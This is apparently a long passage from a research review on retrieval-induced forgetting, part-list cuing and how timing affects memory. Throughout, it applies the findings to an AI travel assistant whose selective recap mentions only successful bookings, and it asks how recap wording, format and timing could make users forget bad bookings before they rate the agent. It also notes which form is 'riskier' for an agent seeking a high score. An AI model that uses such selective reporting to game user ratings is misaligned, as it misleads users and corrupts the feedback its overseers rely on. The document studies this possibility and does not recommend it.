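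The other two experiments used recognition tests after an eight-minute wait. In the third, people answered "old" or "new" to each word, and Abel and Bäuml subtracted false alarms from correct answers. In the fourth, people rated how sure they were on a six-point scale. These ratings make it possible to estimate how well people can tell old words from new ones, regardless of how readily they say "old".

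| Final test | People tested | Speakers' forgetting | Listeners' forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category name | 80 | 11.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Category name and first letter | 80 | 10.3 points | about the same |
| Recognition, old or new | 96 | 11.5 points | 5.7 points (not reliable) |
| Recognition, confidence ratings | 96 | 0.32 on a scale of discriminability | 0.19 on the same scale |

In the third experiment, listeners forgot half as much as speakers, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the fourth, both groups showed reliable forgetting, and listeners forgot reliably less than speakers. Abel and Bäuml concluded that inhibition and blocking both contribute to forgetting in listeners, but that inhibition contributes less than in speakers.

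If they are right, a rating form that names the hotel should help someone who follows a recap more than someone who recalls the month unaided. For a general question, the rates from their first experiment suggest that the selective recap would lower the share of bad bookings among those recalled from 40% to 28%, again more through strengthening than through forgetting. This assumes the user checks the recap as closely as those listeners checked their partners.

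In *The Effect of Item Strength on Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Interaction*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) questioned this division between the two mechanisms. They tested 28 pairs of Chinese students, comparing words that come to mind easily for a category with words that don't. The listeners again judged accuracy, and the test gave only the category name.

| Words, as recalled by listeners | Practiced | Unpracticed | Control |
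|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, studied once | 82.1% | 35.1% | 47.6% |
| Weak, studied once | 63.1% | 27.4% | 29.8% |
| Strong, studied twice | 84.7% | 50.5% | 62.4% |
| Weak, studied twice | 64.3% | 35.7% | 36.1% |

Both speakers and listeners forgot the strong words but not the weak ones. Practice had improved recall of the weak practiced words by 33 points, which should have been enough to block the other weak words in the category. Chu and colleagues therefore attributed the forgetting to inhibition, which should affect only words strong enough to compete with the practiced ones.

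The second experiment, with another 28 pairs, is harder to explain with the inhibition account. Studying the list twice improved memory of the strong words, but listeners forgot no more of them than before (12 points in both cases). Chu and colleagues suggest that extra study may make a word easier to recall without making it compete more when someone retrieves other words. That may be true, but it makes the account harder to test.

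The result for weak words is less decisive than it looks. Listeners who had studied once recalled only about 30% of the weak control words, so there was little room for a further drop, and 28 listeners are too few to rule out a small one. In their meta-analysis, Murayama and colleagues found forgetting of less typical words when people could recall words in any order, as these listeners could. Chu and colleagues accept that blocking may contribute under other conditions.

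None of these findings suggests that listeners and speakers forget through separate processes. In a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people's forgetting as listeners was related to their forgetting as speakers. Researchers disagree about how much each mechanism contributes when someone else does the retrieving.

### Memories of real events

A user's memories of a month of travel are richer than a word list and differ from the agent's records. The agent may have a confirmation number and an arrival time, while the user remembers the queue at the desk. In *Forgetting the Unforgettable Through Conversation*, Coman, Manier and Hirst (2009) tested whether a speaker can cause forgetting in a listener whose memories differ from the speaker's, using memories of September 11, 2001, which people tend to believe they will never lose.

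The 22 participants had lived in the New York area at the time of the attacks. They first answered a questionnaire about their own experiences that day, with questions grouped by features such as time and location. A day later, they talked in pairs about their experiences, for seven minutes on average. If one person mentioned when she woke up, for example, this could prompt her partner to think of when he woke up, but not of when he first heard about the attacks.

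The participants then saw statements about their own day and had to confirm or reject them as quickly as possible. Listeners took about half a standard deviation longer to confirm unpracticed details than control details. They did not make reliably more errors, so there is no evidence that they had lost the memories. The delay is still notable because it followed one short conversation about a day that people must have discussed often before. However, slower recall might not affect a user who has unlimited time to fill in a rating form.

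Stone, Barnier and colleagues (2012), in *Forgetting Our Personal Past*, looked for actual failures of recall. In their first experiment, 48 strangers described events from their own lives in response to cue words such as "happy", "tragedy" and "patient". On a second day, they came back in pairs, and both people studied short descriptions of one member's memories. The speaker recalled half the memories for some of the cue words. The listener rated how relevant each one was to their own identity, not whether it was accurate.

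Listeners later recalled 74% of the practiced memories, 35% of the unpracticed ones and 61% of the control memories. The 26-point gap between unpracticed and control memories is more than twice as large as in Abel and Bäuml's word-list experiment. Whether the memories were the listener's own or the speaker's made no reliable difference. Judging personal relevance was evidently enough to make listeners retrieve memories. This matters for a recap because a user may well ask "Was that a good trip for me?" without wondering whether the recap is accurate.

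The emotional tone of the memories made no reliable difference to the forgetting either. When the memories were their own, listeners recalled 45% of the unpracticed memories for the unpleasant cue words, compared with 73% of the control memories. So a memory's unpleasantness doesn't by itself prevent this forgetting.

But Stone and colleagues did not test whether hearing about good events makes people forget bad ones. Practiced and unpracticed memories shared a cue word, so a speaker who recalled one tragedy made the listener forget another tragedy. In a selective recap, the practiced items are successes and the unpracticed ones are failures. Successes and failures would compete only if the user groups them by something other than outcome, such as "hotels".

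The test also asked people to recall the descriptions they had studied earlier that day. A listener who failed to report a school prom may still have been able to remember it. The speakers in these experiments started soon after the study phase, but a speaker who starts a day later can have the opposite effect on a listener's memory.

Stone and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 couples who had been together for 10 months to 48 years, using mostly experiences the partners had shared. The listeners' results were almost identical to those of strangers, at 76%, 36% and 62%, and the length of their relationship made no difference. Two more experiments replaced the controlled practice with free conversation, one between strangers and one between partners, and listeners showed forgetting in both.

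The setting least like a laboratory was a televised speech. In *Do public speeches induce “collective” forgetting?*, Stone, Luminet and colleagues (2022) surveyed Belgians a week before and a week after King Albert II's address to the country on July 21, 2012. They asked respondents for six facts or issues on each of four political topics, expecting that the king would not cover all four. He spoke about the economy and the conflict between the country's language groups, but not about Brussels or Belgian history.

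Of the 92 people who completed both surveys, only 35 had followed the speech. Afterwards, the 16 French-speakers in this group named an average of 3.0 items on the topics the king had covered, and the 19 Dutch-speakers named 4.5. Before the speech, the averages for French-speakers and Dutch-speakers in the full sample were about equal, at 5.5 and 5.2. Stone, Luminet and colleagues think the French-speakers may have retrieved memories along with the king more readily because many Belgians see him as closer to French-speakers.

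This is weak evidence. The researchers had not planned to compare the language groups, and the statistical test needed to justify analyzing them separately was not significant (*p* = 0.17). People also chose whether to follow the speech, and nobody knows which facts they silently recalled during it. The results justify a larger study, but they don't establish whether a speech, or a monthly recap, has this effect outside the laboratory.

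### What makes a listener retrieve along

If listeners forget only when they retrieve, how much they forget should depend on their reasons for making that effort. Coman and Hirst (2015), in *Social identity and socially shared retrieval-induced forgetting*, tested whether belonging to the same group as the speaker is one such reason. Princeton students listened to someone selectively recall material the students had studied. They forgot related material when they believed the speaker was also a Princeton student, but not when they believed the speaker went to Yale. In a second experiment, Coman and Hirst first got the listeners to think of themselves simply as students, and the forgetting then occurred with speakers from both universities.

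Coman and Hirst attribute this to people's wish to build a shared view of the past with members of their own group. Retrieving memories along with the speaker helps them build it. The same wish could explain why couples forget, even though they have little need to check each other's accuracy.

*Infectious Cognition* (2015) reports an experiment with medical information in which listeners forgot more when they perceived a high risk than when they perceived a low one. They remembered the mentioned information equally well in both conditions. Here too, stronger memories of what the speaker said can't easily explain the difference in forgetting.

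Unlike shared membership, perceived expertise reduces the forgetting a speaker causes in listeners. In *The effect of listening to others remember on subsequent memory*, Koppel, Wohl and colleagues (2014) found that speakers seen as experts caused less forgetting than those seen as non-experts, but more social contagion, in which listeners take over something the speaker says as their own memory, even if it is wrong. In a third experiment, which varied trust directly, speakers whom listeners had no reason to distrust caused less forgetting and more contagion than untrustworthy ones.

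Both results make sense if listeners retrieve memories to check what the speaker says. Listeners who believe the speaker knows the material can accept a statement without comparing it with their own memory, which avoids impairing related memories but makes them miss more errors. If they doubt the speaker, they check each statement and catch more errors, but this checking involves the selective retrieval that impairs related memories.

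Mao, An and colleagues (2021), in *Who Will Influence Memories of Listeners*, also found that non-experts were more likely than experts to cause forgetting in listeners. The topic was euthanasia, on which the listeners had their own opinions. When the conversation was personally relevant to the listeners, experts also caused forgetting, but only if they shared the listeners' attitude. Personal relevance and agreement may therefore give listeners a reason to recall the material along with the speaker, even when they have no need to check the speaker's accuracy.

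Some listeners don't forget even when the experimenters tell them to monitor carefully. In the first experiment of Zhang and colleagues, 60 students took turns as speaker and listener with another student in the room, and 55 others did the same with a recorded voice. Listeners forgot unpracticed words only when the speaker was in the room. Chen and colleagues found forgetting when students read a partner's typed answers, but that partner was also in the room. Zhu and Zhang (2021) examined whether other kinds of conversation have the same effect in *Does a Sense of Social Presence During Conversation Affect Student's Shared Memory?* This question matters for a recap that a program sends as text.

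### More forgetting from a trusted agent, or less

These experiments suggest that two kinds of trust in an agent have opposite effects on forgetting. Users should forget less when they believe the agent's account is accurate, because they have less reason to check it. They should forget more when they feel the agent is on their side, if people retrieve along with software as they do with members of their own group.

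In a routine recap, the user's trust in the assistant's accuracy seems more likely to determine how much they forget than a wish to build a shared past with it. The assistant made the bookings and holds the records, so the user has good reason to treat it as the expert. Users may not want to build a shared past with a travel assistant, although some might with an agent they have talked to every day for a year. None of these experiments used an AI speaker, so the group effect is especially uncertain here. The evidence suggests that a trusted agent would cause less retrieval-induced forgetting than a distrusted one.

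The results from couples are the main reason for caution. Stone and colleagues had considered that people might not retrieve memories themselves while a partner whose memory they trust is talking, yet couples showed about as much forgetting as strangers. In the controlled version, listeners had to rate personal relevance, which may have made them retrieve whether or not they trusted the speaker. But the free conversations included no such task. Trust in a partner's accuracy may have reduced retrieval while closeness increased it, leaving no visible difference between couples and strangers.

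The user's expertise also varies with what the recap is about. The user knows less than the assistant about which fare it paid, but more about whether the room was quiet. A user who reads "Your stay in Denver went well" has reason to consult their own memory, even if they trust the assistant completely. They have much less reason to do so when they read "Booked three nights in Denver at $140."

The trusted agent's recap could still do harm even if it caused less forgetting. A user who accepts the recap without checking it may also accept the impression that the month went smoothly, and that impression could affect the rating even if the user can still remember every bad booking.

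Surprisingly, a selective recap might cause more forgetting when the user distrusts the agent. Suppose the four bad bookings have made the user suspicious, so they check the recap line by line, asking whether the Denver flight was really on time and whether the Chicago hotel was really close to the office. Each question makes them retrieve a success, which could make the failures harder to recall. An agent with a worse record might then benefit more from a selective recap, at least through forgetting.

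This holds only if the user checks nothing beyond what the recap mentions. A suspicious user may also wonder what the assistant left out and try to recall the failures, and retrieval practice will then strengthen their memory of each one they recall. Cuc and colleagues, like Abel and Bäuml, asked listeners to judge only what the speaker said, not what was missing. An experiment could give all users the same selective recap, then ask half to check whether it is accurate and half to check whether it is complete. If concurrent retrieval explains the forgetting, users who check accuracy should recall fewer of the bad bookings than users who check completeness.

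## Whether reading a recap has the same effect as retrieving

A listener who judges whether a speaker is right has to search their own memory, but someone who reads "Your stay in Denver went well" already has the answer and may not search theirs. If only retrieval causes forgetting, a user could read a positive recap of the six good bookings without the four bad ones becoming any harder to recall.

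### Studying again and retrieving

Psychologists have two ways to strengthen *orange* without making people search for it among other fruits. In restudy, people see "fruit–orange" again. In noncompetitive practice, they see "fr___–orange" and recall the category. This requires retrieval, but *banana* shouldn't compete because it can't be the answer. The inhibition account predicts no forgetting of *banana* in either case. The blocking account allows for forgetting in both if practice strengthens the link between "fruit" and *orange*.

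Early experiments supported the inhibition account. Bäuml and Kliegl cite Ciranni and Shimamura (1999), who found forgetting after people retrieved some of the items but not after they restudied them. Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (2000) likewise found forgetting after ordinary retrieval practice but not after noncompetitive practice.

A third experiment in their review, by Bäuml and Aslan (2004), is the most useful for written recaps. In it, 108 students studied lists of 12 words from one category and then went over four of the words in one of three ways. One group recalled the four words from their first letters. Another read them aloud as a second chance to learn them. The third also read them aloud, but the experimenters advised this group to use the words later as cues for recalling the rest. After three minutes of arithmetic and similar tasks, the students tried to recall the other eight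 words from the category name and first letters.

| What students did with four words | Recall of the other eight | Recall of control words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved them | 67.9% | 75.2% | 7.3 points |
| Read them to learn them | 73.6% | 74.0% | 0.4 points (not reliable) |
| Read them to use as cues | 70.8% | 77.3% | 6.5 points |

Both reading groups saw the same words for three seconds each, but only the students who expected to use them as cues forgot other words. Bäuml and Aslan think these students silently retrieved the cue words while trying to recall the others. If so, the wording of a recap could matter. For example, users might forget other bookings after reading "Here are some of your bookings, to help you remember the month" but not after reading "Here is what I booked this month."

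Reading the words to learn them raised their later recall from 52% to 74%, so a recap that the user only reads could still affect recall by strengthening memory of the outcomes it includes.

The students also had to recall the other eight words before the four they had reread, whereas a user filling in a rating form can start with the good bookings. In a 1997 experiment by Bäuml, extra study time for some words reduced recall of the others when the stronger words were recalled first, but not when they were recalled last. So just reading a recap might still cause some forgetting on a rating form, through blocking.

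### When reading is enough

Raaijmakers and Jakab (2012) argued in *Retrieval-induced forgetting without competition* that the early experiments had not tested blocking fairly, because completing "fr___" while looking at *orange* is so easy that it may hardly strengthen the link between *fruit* and *orange*.

They also questioned a comparison that Anderson, Bjork and Bjork had relied on. People in the 2000 experiment later recalled the practiced words equally well after both kinds of practice, which seemed to show that both strengthened the words equally. But these people got no feedback, and in ordinary practice without it, people tend to retrieve the same words in every round and miss the same others. The words they retrieve may become far stronger than recall requires, and so block other words more, without raising average recall.

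Raaijmakers and Jakab simulated the 2000 experiment with a simple version of SAM, a memory model without inhibition. The model reproduced the equal recall of practiced words and produced clear forgetting only after ordinary practice. To get these results, they had to assume that ordinary practice added about nine times as much strength as noncompetitive practice. The simulation shows only that blocking could explain the experiment's results. The point about feedback doesn't apply to Ciranni and Shimamura, who provided it.

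Raaijmakers and Jakab then made noncompetitive practice harder. In Amsterdam, 36 students studied uncommon examples of properties, such as "round–button". During practice, they saw "button", had to type "round" with no letters as hints, and then saw the correct answer. Twenty minutes later, they recalled 64% of the practiced words, 38% of the unpracticed words and 44% of the control words.

The students had to type *button* as well as "round", and they might have had to retrieve *button* from memory while looking down at the keyboard. So in a second experiment, 24 students typed only the property. They recalled 41% of the unpracticed words and 47% of the control words, the same gap of six points.

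Rupprecht and Bäuml's rating and picturing tasks are closer to reading a recap than recalling a property is, because people saw the whole pair. Each row of the table comes from a different group of 36 students, who also did ordinary retrieval practice with other categories.

| Alternative to ordinary retrieval | Unpracticed words after this task | Unpracticed words after ordinary retrieval | Control words |
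|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the category from the item | 43.5% | 40.4% | 51.5% |
| Rating the item's pleasantness | 62.7% | 61.1% | 71.3% |
| Picturing the item | 54.3% | 54.3% | 66.1% |

Rating and picturing caused about as much forgetting as retrieval, even though the test asked for the unpracticed words first. In the corresponding recognition experiments, only retrieval caused forgetting, but rating and picturing strengthened the practiced items more than retrieval did, so greater strengthening doesn't explain the forgetting there.

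The two-factor account still does not easily explain the recall results. If retrieval causes inhibition as well as blocking, people should forget more after retrieving than after rating or picturing, but they didn't. Rupprecht and Bäuml suggest that retrieval may cause less blocking than rereading does, which would hide the effect of the extra inhibition. Alternatively, students who rated an item a second time may have remembered their first rating, in which case the rating task also involved some retrieval.

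How the user reads the recap could therefore matter more than the fact that it is written. Skimming a list of bookings resembles restudy. But a user who stops at each line to consider whether the trip was good is doing something close to the pleasantness rating, and might then find the bad hotel harder to recall.

The effect of a recap also depends on how long after the events the user reads it. Bäuml and Dobler compared retrieval with restudy when people could easily return mentally to the study context and when they could not, for instance after a long wait. Bäuml and Kliegl's review concludes that practice after a delay can improve recall of unpracticed items even if it involves no retrieval. Reading about successful bookings from early in the month might therefore help the user recall the failed ones.

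### A list beside the rating form

Suppose the assistant instead puts the six good bookings on the same page as the rating form. Psychologists have studied a similar arrangement, called part-list cuing, since the 1960s. People who see some words from a list while they try to recall the rest often recall fewer of the remaining words than people who see none.

*The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (2018) reviews three explanations. The visible words may block the others, or people may silently retrieve the visible words and suppress the others. The third explanation is strategy disruption. People often have their own order for recalling things, such as going through a month week by week, and a list in a different order makes them lose their place.

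The explanation seems to depend on how well people connected the items when they learned them. Bäuml and Aslan (2006) showed people some of the words during a first test but not during a second. The impairment disappeared on the second test when people had formed many connections among the words, as strategy disruption predicts, but persisted when they had formed few, which fits inhibition better.

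A user who remembers May as a sequence of trips might therefore recall the bad hotel once the list is hidden. If the bookings were mostly unrelated, hiding the list might not help. In either case, the list's effect depends on timing, because a list of this kind improved recall when people were tested 48 hours after studying.

The length of the list may also matter. Roediger, Stellon and Tulving (1977) gave people 32 words from a list of 48 as cues. The cues impaired recall less when people saw them before the test than when they stayed in view during it. A long recap may impair recall less if the user reads it and closes it before opening the form.

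The loss would be modest at the rates in Bäuml and Aslan's first experiment. With four bad bookings per user, a drop of 6.5 percentage points means that roughly one user in four would recall one fewer bad booking.

A list beside the form could have a larger effect even if users forget nothing. People in part-list cuing experiments try to recall the missing words, but a user who only has to pick a score may not try to recall anything. They may base the score on the six good bookings, as if those were the whole month. To find out whether users had forgotten the bad bookings or just not tried to recall them, an experimenter would have to collect the score and then ask users to name everything that went wrong.

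### Brand names

Marketing researchers have tested whether naming one brand makes people less likely to think of its rivals. These experiments use knowledge that people picked up over years outside the laboratory. However, knowing that a brand exists is different from remembering a particular experience, such as a bad night in a hotel.

*Comparing the Recall Inhibition Effects of Affect and Cognition* (Fukawa and Erevelles, 2005) cites 1985 work by Alba and Chattopadhyay as showing that naming just two brands can reduce recall of the others. Naming some brands can also improve recall, depending on how much consumers know about the product. *Salience Effects in Brand Recall* (Alba and Chattopadhyay, 1986) reported that making a single brand more prominent reduced recall of its competitors in five experiments, each with a different type of product. In the shampoo experiment, people who had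 concentrated on one brand for a minute named an average of 8.88 others, compared with 10.44 for people who had only seen its name.

A 2001 replication by Vieceli and Sharp, in *The Inhibiting Effect of Brand Salience on Brand Name Recall*, did not find this. For shampoo, the averages were 7.5 after a minute's concentration and 7.07 without it, and the difference was not reliable. For breakfast cereal, the result changed with time:

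| Before naming other cereals, people | Named in 30 seconds | Named in four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on Corn Flakes | 3.03 | 11.07 |
| Read an advertisement for Corn Flakes | 2.67 | 10.17 |
| Concentrated on a clothing brand | 3.63 | 9.37 |

People who had thought about Corn Flakes named fewer other cereals at first, but more by the end. Vieceli and Sharp say their way of counting brands may have exaggerated the early deficit. If the deficit was real, it matters for ratings, because many users will give a score within seconds, before the later memories come to mind.

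Fukawa and Erevelles tested whether the tone of an advertisement affects how many other brands people recall. They invented a toothpaste called Jade and advertised it either with happy, embracing couples or with a list of its strengths. A control group saw advertisements for another type of product. In 30 seconds, people who had seen the couples named an average of 3.96 other toothpastes, compared with 4.69 after the factual advertisements and 4.96 in the control group. Only the emotional advertisements reliably reduced recall in that time. After four minutes, the averages were 6.08, 7.23 and 7.38.

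The experimenters had also asked people to recall the advertised brands before they listed toothpastes, so the effect didn't come purely from reading. But both groups that saw Jade did this recall task, so it doesn't explain why the emotional advertisements had more effect. A recap that celebrates a perfect weekend in Denver might therefore make the bad hotel harder to recall than a recap that lists dates and prices would. This is a guess from one experiment with one invented brand.

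### Speakers on a screen

An assistant could also deliver its recap aloud. Zhang and colleagues had found that a recorded voice caused no forgetting, so Zhu and Zhang tested whether a video would. In their study, 31 students sat face to face with a speaker, and 31 others watched a video of a speaker looking into the camera. The students had to look the speaker in the eye and listen carefully, but they did not have to judge the accuracy of what they heard.

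| Speaker | Weakly related words: practiced | Weakly related words: control | Strongly related words: unpracticed | Strongly related words: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the room | 73% | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| On video | 59% | 31% | 35% | 52% |

Students who watched the speaker on video forgot about as much as students who had the speaker in the room, although they felt much less socially connected to the speaker. This feeling of connection was not reliably related to how much individual students forgot. The speaker in the room strengthened the practiced words more, but without causing the extra forgetting that a simple blocking account would predict.

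Zhu and Zhang suggest that listeners may need to see a person's face for forgetting to occur. They point out that Coman and Hirst found forgetting with audio recordings but also showed listeners the speaker's photo. Zhu and Zhang's own experiment had no voice-only group, so it couldn't test this idea. It also doesn't show whether an animated face on an AI agent would have the same effect as a person's face.

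Listeners don't always retrieve as much as speakers do, even when they monitor what the speaker says. In *The Testing Effect in a Social Setting*, Abel and Roediger (2018) had pairs of people practice vocabulary, with one person answering aloud and the other monitoring the answers. In two experiments, the listeners had benefited less than the speakers two days later. In a third, the listeners monitored their own silent recall instead and benefited about as much as the speakers. The study tested whether practice strengthens memory, not whether it causes forgetting, but it suggests that people often retrieve incompletely when they follow someone else's account.

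Experiments with AI speakers have so far studied false memories instead. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues had people read an article and then read an honest or misleading summary of it, discuss it with an honest or misleading chatbot, or do neither. The misleading chatbot caused more false memories than the misleading summary did. But adding false details differs from omitting true ones, because a person can accept a false detail without retrieving anything, while retrieval-induced forgetting requires them to retrieve some true events and then fail to recall others.

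### Four forms of recap

The assistant could present the same six successes in at least four ways. The table lists the closest experimental task for each and the mechanisms probably involved.

| Form of recap | Closest task | Inhibition | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list to read | Restudy | Little or none | Some, especially if the user evaluates each booking |
| A spoken summary | Listening to a speaker | Some, if the user retrieves along | Some |
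| A question, such as "Remember the hotel I found?" | Retrieval practice | Likely | Likely |
| A list shown with the rating form | Part-list cuing | Likely if the bookings are loosely connected | Likely; the list may also disrupt the user's order of recall |

A plain list read well in advance of the rating should cause the least forgetting. The spoken summary is harder to rank because its effect depends on whether the user silently recalls the trips while listening. Someone cooking dinner, for example, may hear every word but retrieve very little.

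A recap that asks a question is closest to the original experiments, since the user has to recall the right hotel from among several. But it counts as retrieval practice only if the user tries to answer. If the recap prints the hotel's name on the next line, an impatient user will read on and restudy the name instead of retrieving it. A more specific question, such as "Remember the quiet hotel by the river in Denver?", also leaves the user less to retrieve.

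No experiment described here has compared all four forms. An experimenter could do so by giving four groups of users the same successes, each group in a different form, while a fifth group reads about household bills as the control. The experimenter could then test free recall and recognition of the bad bookings.

If an agent is trying to get a high score, asking a question is also riskier than presenting a list. A user asked "Remember the hotel I found?" may think first of one that was an hour's travel from the meeting. Recalling that failure will probably make it easier to remember when the user rates the agent.

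## How timing can erase or reverse the effect

In most of the experiments described so far, people went over part of the material within minutes of learning it and took the test soon afterward. A user might read a recap of a trip two weeks after it ended and rate the assistant a week later. The forgetting tends to fade as the time between the recap and the rating (the rating delay) grows. A longer wait between the trip and the recap (the recap lag) can reverse the effect, so that going over the good bookings helps the user recall the bad ones, which is called retrieval-induced facilitation.

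### How long the forgetting lasts

In five earlier studies, people tested within minutes of practice showed forgetting, but those tested 24 hours later did not. Two other studies found forgetting after a week. It would be odd for the effect to disappear within a day and return within a week, so the studies probably differed in something besides the delay. Meixensperger and Bäuml (2026), in *Items that are Subject to Retrieval-induced Forgetting show Slowed Forgetting over Time*, therefore tested four delays with the same procedure.

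In the first experiment, 192 German speakers studied 36 nouns from six categories, such as trees and kitchen utensils. They then practiced recalling half of the words from three of the categories, three times each, and got about 90% right. A quarter of the participants took the final test after one minute, and the others after four hours, 24 hours or seven days. The test gave each word's category name and first letter as cues, and the unpracticed words came before the practiced ones.

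The second experiment had 128 participants. Half practiced some words from every category, while the other half practiced nothing and served as the control group. Everyone took all four tests, each on different categories, so nobody had to recall the same word twice.

| Time from practice to test | Forgetting, first experiment (d) | Forgetting, second experiment (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.78 | 0.67 |
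| 4 hours | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 24 hours | 0.18 (not significant) | 0.22 (not significant) |
| 7 days | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

These effect sizes are in standard deviations, but they were calculated differently in the two experiments, so they are better for comparing delays within each experiment than for comparing the experiments. In the first experiment, the data after seven days were about nine times as likely if there was no forgetting as if there was some. In the second, they were about seven times as likely. After 24 hours, the ratios were only about four to one, so a little forgetting may have remained.

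The gap between unpracticed and control words could close because people recover the unpracticed words, or because they forget the control words until both are equally hard to recall. To compare the rates of forgetting, Meixensperger and Bäuml fitted a curve to each type of word:

*r(t) = a(1 + t)^−b*

Here *r(t)* is the share of words people recall *t* hours after practice, *a* is the share they recall right away, and *b* sets how steeply recall falls. The curve drops quickly at first and then flattens. Suppose people start by recalling 60% of the control words, with *b* at 0.10, and 50% of the unpracticed words, with *b* at 0.065. After four hours, they recall 51% of the control words and 45% of the unpracticed words. After a day, they recall 43% and 41%, and after a week, 36% of each.

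These values are invented, but they match the pattern in the experiments, where *b* was reliably smaller for the unpracticed words. In the example, people forget 40% of the control words they could recall at first, but only 28% of the unpracticed ones. If they had forgotten 40% of both, they would end the week recalling 30% of the unpracticed words, still six points below the control words.

So the user may not remember the bad hotel any better a week after the recap than on the day they read it. By then, they would also have forgotten roughly as many comparable problems with the household bills.

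Some memories do seem to come back, though. In *On the durability of retrieval-induced forgetting*, Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) reanalyzed data from students who had taken the same test after five minutes and after a week. The students missed 6.5% of the unpracticed words on the first test but recalled them on the second, compared with 3.3% of the control words. However, they had missed more unpracticed words on the first test, so they had more to recover.

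Three accounts of what causes the forgetting can explain why it fades, so the fading doesn't settle the dispute between them. Inhibition can explain the fading if suppressed memories recover by themselves, and blocking can explain it if interference between the words weakens with time. The context account predicts it because the effects of a change in context wear off fairly quickly.

### Strengthening lasts longer

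The practiced words kept their advantage over the week, with no significant decline in either of Meixensperger and Bäuml's experiments. The scores were noisy (people recalled some groups of words better after 24 hours than after four), so a small decline could have gone unnoticed.

For a delayed rating, whether the strengthening lasts matters more than whether the forgetting does. If the successes in a selective recap are still easier to recall a week later, the recap could skew what comes to mind when the user rates the assistant, even if it no longer makes any failure harder to recall. In the earlier illustration with ten bookings, strengthening alone reduced the share of bad bookings among those the user recalled from 40% to 30%.

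But the people in these experiments had retrieved each practiced word three times, whereas a user may read a recap only once. Bäuml and Kliegl describe a 2006 study by Roediger and Karpicke in which people either reread prose passages or practiced recalling them. Those who reread did slightly better on a test five minutes later, but those who practiced recall did much better after two days or a week. A plain list of good bookings may therefore strengthen users' memory of them for less time than a recap that asks, "Remember the hotel I found?"

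### Forgetting that lasted a week

Garcia-Bajos, Migueles and Anderson (2009), in *Script knowledge modulates retrieval-induced forgetting for eyewitness events*, found forgetting a week after practice. Storm and colleagues consider the study weak evidence for lasting inhibition because people could recall the details in any order. However, a later analysis of the study's data gave some evidence that the order of recall did not cause the forgetting.

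A general question on a rating form also lets users recall outcomes in any order. If blocking depends on strengthening, and strengthening lasts a week, blocking might last as long on such a question. Meixensperger and Bäuml's tests would largely have missed this because they were designed to limit blocking. However, MacLeod and Macrae did not control the order of recall either, and they found no forgetting after 24 hours in *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2001).

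In their own experiment, Storm and colleagues controlled the order and used different words in each test. Their 64 students studied 48 category-word pairs for one second each, then did five rounds of practice. The practice cues called for category members that had not been on the list, such as *mango*. The students recalled 15.3 percentage points fewer of the studied words from these categories than of the control words after five minutes, and 8.9 points fewer after a week.

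Meixensperger and Bäuml suggest that the extra rounds may explain why the forgetting lasted. They can't be the whole explanation, because Storm and colleagues repeated the experiment with three rounds, as Meixensperger and Bäuml had, and still found a gap of 5.3 points after a week. That result only just reached significance, with an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Meixensperger and Bäuml's first experiment, with 48 people at each delay, had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small. The two sets of results may therefore be less contradictory than they look, since the forgetting is either gone or small a week after practice.

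How long the forgetting lasts could also depend on the type of material. *Low involvement of preexisting associations makes retrieval-induced forgetting long lasting* (2015) reports two experiments, one with an immediate test and one with a test after 24 hours. Forgetting lasted longer when the practiced and unpracticed items had few associations from before the experiment. People have associated oranges with bananas since childhood, but a hotel in Denver and a rental car in Chicago may have nothing in common except the assistant that booked them, so forgetting of bookings might last longer than forgetting of fruits.

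Recalling some events may later make closely connected ones easier to remember. Meixensperger and Bäuml cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which people connected the items while learning them. Practicing some of the items had no effect on recall of the others at first, but improved it 24 hours later. A recap that mentions only a trip's successes could therefore make the failures from that trip easier to recall the next day.

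### What repeated recaps would do

A user who gets a weekly recap from an assistant might read about the successes several times before giving a rating. In *Accelerated relearning after retrieval-induced forgetting*, Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2008) gave 240 students one, two or three rounds of practice. These students practiced new members of the categories, like the students in the 2012 experiments.

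| Rounds of practice | Unpracticed words recalled | Control words recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One | 29% | 30% |
| Two | 26% | 31% |
| Three | 22% | 31% |

One round of practice had almost no effect, but forgetting grew with each round and reached 15 points after five in the 2012 experiment. The practiced words were never on the original list, so a series of recaps may not have to repeat the same successes to cause forgetting. Each week's good hotels could compete in memory with the same bad hotel from the first week.

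However, these students finished all their practice within minutes of studying the list. By the second weekly recap, the first week's trips are at least a week old, and selective retrieval after that long a delay tends to help people recall the rest. Four weekly recaps may therefore not have the same effect as four rounds of practice in one session.

A series of recaps also leaves more time for something to remind the user of the failures. When the students saw the unpracticed and control words again between three rounds of practice, the forgetting disappeared (44% against 43%). In the groups tested after one or two rounds, seeing the words again helped the unpracticed words more, raising their recall from 31% to 45%, compared with 36% to 42% for the control words.

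Storm and colleagues had predicted this from a theory that separates how well a person has learned something from how easily it comes to mind at the moment. According to the theory, a reminder strengthens a memory more when the memory is hard to recall. A refund email for the bad hotel could therefore undo the effect of a selective recap, and might leave the user remembering the hotel slightly better than with no recap. The evidence for that further improvement fell just short of statistical significance.

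Without reminders, even brief forgetting could have lasting consequences. Suppose the user reads the recap in the afternoon and tells a colleague about the month over dinner. If the good bookings come to mind more easily, they will probably dominate the conversation, and talking about them is more retrieval practice. Several early studies of long-term forgetting had a similar problem because they tested people on the same words soon after practice and again later, so the words people recalled the first time got extra practice. Storm and colleagues avoided this by testing each word only once, but they point out that people's recall isn't controlled this way in everyday life and that the gap could grow over time.

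### How a late recap can help

In *Selective memory retrieval in social groups*, Abel and Bäuml (2015) tested what happens when a speaker waits before recalling part of the material. Paired students each studied a list of 15 unrelated nouns. In some pairs, the speaker recalled ten of the words aloud while the listener checked them for accuracy, and then the listener tried to recall the other five. For comparison, speakers in other pairs recalled these five words before the other ten.

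Three minutes after study, people recalled 39.4% of the five words when tested on them first, but only 24.4% after listening to a speaker recall the other ten. A day after study, people recalled 21.9% when tested on the five words first and 36.3% after listening. Listening to the speaker lowered recall by 15 points at three minutes, but after a day it offset most of the forgetting that had occurred since then.

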